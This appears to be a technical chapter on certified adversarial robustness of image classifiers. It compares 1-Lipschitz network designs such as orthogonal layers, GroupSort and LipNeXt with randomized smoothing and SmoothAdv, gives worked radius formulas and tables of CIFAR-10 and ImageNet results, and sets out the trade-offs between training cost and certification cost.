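A network with a known Lipschitz constant can certify a new input in the same forward pass that classifies it, without a verifier. Randomized smoothing gives a similar certificate for almost any network, but only after classifying thousands of noisy copies of the input. Most results for both methods use Euclidean distance, so they are not directly comparable with the maximum-norm results for certified training.

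### A safe radius from the top two scores

Suppose the vector of class scores has Euclidean Lipschitz constant L, and the top class leads the runner-up by m. An input change of length r moves the score vector by at most L·r. The lead shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts, and it then shrinks by √2·L·r. The label cannot change while this is less than m, so

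safe radius = m ÷ (√2·L)

With L = 1 and scores of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, the top score leads by 0.8 and the safe radius is 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57. With L = 10, the radius falls to 0.057. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for other norms. In the maximum norm, both scores can move by the full L·r, so 2 replaces √2 in the denominator.

A large lead doesn't guarantee robustness when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a lead of 10.2. If the network had L = 1, that lead would protect the image out to a distance of 7.2, but it actually disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

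### Why multiplying layer norms gives a loose bound

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so the usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights stretch any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but it is loose unless every layer stretches the same direction the most. For example, if one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next halves x1 and doubles x2, together they leave every input unchanged. The true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million, and so a certified radius about a million times too small. Semidefinite programs, which bound all the layers jointly, are more accurate but scale poorly to large networks,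 according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025).

Orthogonal weight matrices remove the problem for linear layers. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so the product of any number of them has a constant of exactly 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, make each weight matrix W nearly orthogonal by repeating

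W ← W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW))

Each iteration changes a stretching factor s to s·(3 − s²)/2, so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 over four iterations. Training uses two or three iterations per forward pass, then 15 or more at the end, when the certificate matters.

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the weights, which guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and tends to produce nearly orthogonal matrices. For a different bound L, the designer can multiply the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by L.

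### Sorting instead of ReLU

Limiting every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 makes ReLU networks less expressive. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x). To compute it with two hidden units, a ReLU network needs the weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Both weight vectors have length √2, so they must be scaled down to length 1, which changes the output to |x|/2.

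Sorting the two hidden values avoids this loss. The first layer gives x/√2 and −x/√2, and sorting puts the larger one, |x|/√2, first. Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give exactly |x|. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient, whereas a ReLU sets part of the gradient to zero. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network has norm-limited weights and applies a ReLU, or any other increasing activation, to each unit separately, it can have a slope of 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear.

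Their activation, GroupSort, sorts units within small groups; with groups of two, it is called MaxMin. They prove that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for the maximum norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm. They cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate all such functions if they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

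### A constraint built in or only encouraged

A 1-Lipschitz network satisfies the constraint for every pair of inputs, whatever its training data, whereas the penalties described earlier apply to only some pairs. The constraint also holds where it may not be needed, including regions that contain no realistic images, while PGD training acts only near the training examples.

A penalty that pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality is in between. It acts on the weights and so covers all inputs, but it competes with the classification loss and may never reach zero.

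Built-in constraints still depend on correct code. Many implementations estimate the spectral norm with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the iteration stops early, L is too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and colleagues that exploited flaws in one published certifier. The certifier reported that a model was robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

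A small L does not by itself produce large leads, so the training loss must penalize small ones. One common loss subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. A typical offset is √2·L·ε, the lead needed to certify a target radius ε.

### Seven 1-Lipschitz layers on equal terms

Convolutions are harder to constrain than ordinary linear layers, and researchers have proposed many methods for doing so. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven of them with the same architecture, loss and training time on one A100 GPU. They trained networks of four sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and tuned each setting with 16 random trials.

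The table shows certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 after 24 hours of training, using the best size for each method. The last two columns compare each layer with an ordinary convolution.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Training time | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 21.2 | About 3 times as long | Several convolutions |
| CPL | 65.2 | 20.3 | Slightly longer | Two convolutions |
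| LOT | 64.6 | 21.9 | Much longer | Fourier transforms |
| SLL | 62.8 | 18.8 | Similar for small networks | Two convolutions |
| AOL | 61.5 | 21.0 | Similar for small networks | No extra work |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 17.2 | Much longer | No extra work |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 19.5 | Much longer | Fourier transforms |

LOT, Cayley and BCOP also need far more memory as networks grow, and the largest LOT network did not fit in 80 gigabytes. The medium-sized networks usually did better than the large ones, which completed fewer epochs in the time allowed.

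Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when compute is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when predictions must be fast. CPL estimates its spectral norm by power iteration, so its certificates are sound only if that estimate has converged.

### Why certified accuracy stays low

The best and worst layers in the table are only about five points apart on CIFAR-10, which suggests that something other than the choice of layer limits the results. An earlier paper, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), held that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, the follow-up by Prach and Lampert, found the opposite. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network classified almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly with a certified radius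 of 1, but it did much worse on test images.

A 1-Lipschitz architecture can still reach high clean accuracy. One such design reached 93.2% with one loss, but had no certified accuracy. Changing only the loss gave it 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

A constructed example shows how robustness can require more data. Each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and a random table assigns a label to every combination. One more coordinate is tiny, and its sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign to classify every input correctly. An attacker can erase the tiny coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. With 22 large coordinates the table has 4.2 million entries, and 50,000 training examples reveal at most 1.2% of them. On the remaining entries, no learning method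 can do better than guessing on average.

CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained reached 85% test accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network could certify only 9% of the images, even on the training set. This makes the data explanation plausible for real images, though real labels are not random tables and need far fewer examples.

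### The best current figures

The best Euclidean results come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their optimiser moves each weight matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, so training does not have to orthogonalise the weights separately in every forward pass. They replace convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels, which preserve length exactly, and use the absolute value as the activation function.

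| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Generated training images | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | Yes | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | No | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | No | 41.0 | 22.4 |

A radius of 36/255 is small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about two thirds of one level out of 255.

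Training with generated images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% for a network of 256 million parameters, which fits the data explanation. Doubling the network's size then added 2.5 percentage points at a radius of 36/255 but less than one point at 108/255. The ImageNet networks have 2 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues trained a separate one for each radius.

Brau and colleagues note that training at lower numerical precision, as LipNeXt does, makes the Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. They also know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii. Standard attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its slope is unbounded.

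### The limit for the maximum norm

In the maximum norm, a linear layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the absolute weights of each unit sum to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this constraint makes some very simple tasks almost impossible to certify.

Suppose each of d inputs is 0 or 1, and the label is positive if at least one of them is 1. The largest input is a 1-Lipschitz score that separates the classes by 1, so a robust radius of ½ is possible. To stay 1-Lipschitz, a single unit that treats all inputs alike can give each a weight of only 1/d. Its output is 0 when all inputs are 0 and 1/d when a single input is 1. If the threshold is halfway between these values, raising every input from 0 to 1/(2d) changes its prediction.

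For this task and many like it, Zhang and colleagues construct datasets on which no network of norm-limited layers and unit-by-unit activations, however deep, can certify a radius above 1/(2d), where d is the number of inputs. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, this limit is about 0.0006. The theorem doesn't cover MNIST, but MNIST resembles the constructed datasets in that its pixels are nearly all black or white.

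Sorting activations avoid the limit because they can compute a maximum. But MaxMin compares only two values at a time, and for some of these functions it needs a number of layers proportional to d. A better unit for this norm outputs the largest coordinate difference between its input and a stored vector, and two layers of such units can represent all of these 0-or-1 functions. Zhang and colleagues combine both ideas in SortNet, which beat the previous best certified result on a reduced version of ImageNet with 22 times less training time.

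### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, leave the network's structure alone and change how it makes predictions. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Let p be the probability of the top class under this noise and q that of the runner-up. The prediction cannot change within the Euclidean radius

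R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

In the proof for two classes, the easiest network to fool among those with the same p is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack. Moving the input by a distance r lowers this classifier's probability for the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). No method can certify a larger radius from p and q alone.

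Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constraint. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of each class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original network. The gap between two classes' transformed probabilities can therefore shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ, which gives the formula for R.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so randomized smoothing estimates a lower bound for p from samples and accepts a small chance of error. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the bound is p ≥ 0.993 at an error rate of 0.1%, and the largest certifiable radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times more computation but increases this radius by only about half, to 1.91.

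Hu and colleagues object that any chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that lowering that chance takes many more samples. The second objection is weak when the votes are unanimous, because reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. The large number of samples needed even at the higher error rate is a more serious drawback.

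Adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had 67% clean accuracy with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. It certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 37% at a radius of 1 with σ = 0.5.

### SmoothAdv: PGD against the smoothed classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added a PGD search. Their method, SmoothAdv, works like this for each training image:

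1. Draw m noise samples, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Take T search steps. Each one averages the network's probabilities over the m noisy copies and moves the image to increase the loss of that average.
3. Add the same m noise samples to the result and train on all m copies.

The search for a harmful change must average the correct class's probability over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Suppose one change gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 on both of two noisy copies, and another gives 0.98 and 0.02. The first does more harm to the smoothed classifier because its average probability is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the second. But the average of the separate losses is 1.20 for the first and 1.97 for the second, so a search that maximized this average would pick the wrong change. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network also gave noticeably worse certificates,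 because it does not prepare the network for noise.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Each entry comes from the best network for that radius, so no single network achieves all the accuracies in a row.

| Training | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61 | 43 | 22 | 7 |
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 38 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv with pre-training and semi-supervised learning | 81 | 63 | 37 | 18 |

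On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. The certificates remain valid even if the search for adversarial inputs during training misses the worst one, because they depend only on the trained network's predictions under noise. However, a weak search produces a network with smaller certified radii.

### Training cost against prediction cost

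In the next table, a pass in training means one forward and one backward pass per image.

| Method | Training passes | Work to certify one input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, K steps | K + 1 | Usually out of reach | None |
| MTL-IBP, K steps | K + 2 | A complete verifier, 27 seconds on average on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Proof, maximum norm |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | 1, with more work per layer | One forward pass | Proof, usually Euclidean |
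| Smoothing | 1 | Up to 100,000 forward passes | Probabilistic, Euclidean |
| SmoothAdv | m·(T + 1) | Up to 100,000 forward passes | Probabilistic, Euclidean |

As the number of certified predictions grows, smoothing soon takes more computation than the PGD search in training. By the earlier estimate, a search step takes about as much work as two forward passes, so ten steps per image over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images add about 100 million forward passes. Smoothing with 100,000 copies per input takes the same number to certify 1,000 predictions. The copies are independent, so extra GPUs can shorten the wait, but they do not reduce the total work.

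Networks with 1-Lipschitz layers add little computation to training or inference, and their main drawback is lower accuracy. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt network has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed 50-layer network, which is seven years older and far smaller, has 57% and 37%. Smoothing is practical for occasional decisions that can wait, but a system that must certify every camera frame needs a 1-Lipschitz network.

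PGD-trained networks keep the most accuracy, but their robustness is not proven. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the best certified accuracy with SmoothAdv is 22 percentage points below the accuracy under attack of the leading network on RobustBench. Certification explains only part of this gap, because the RobustBench network is also newer and its accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.
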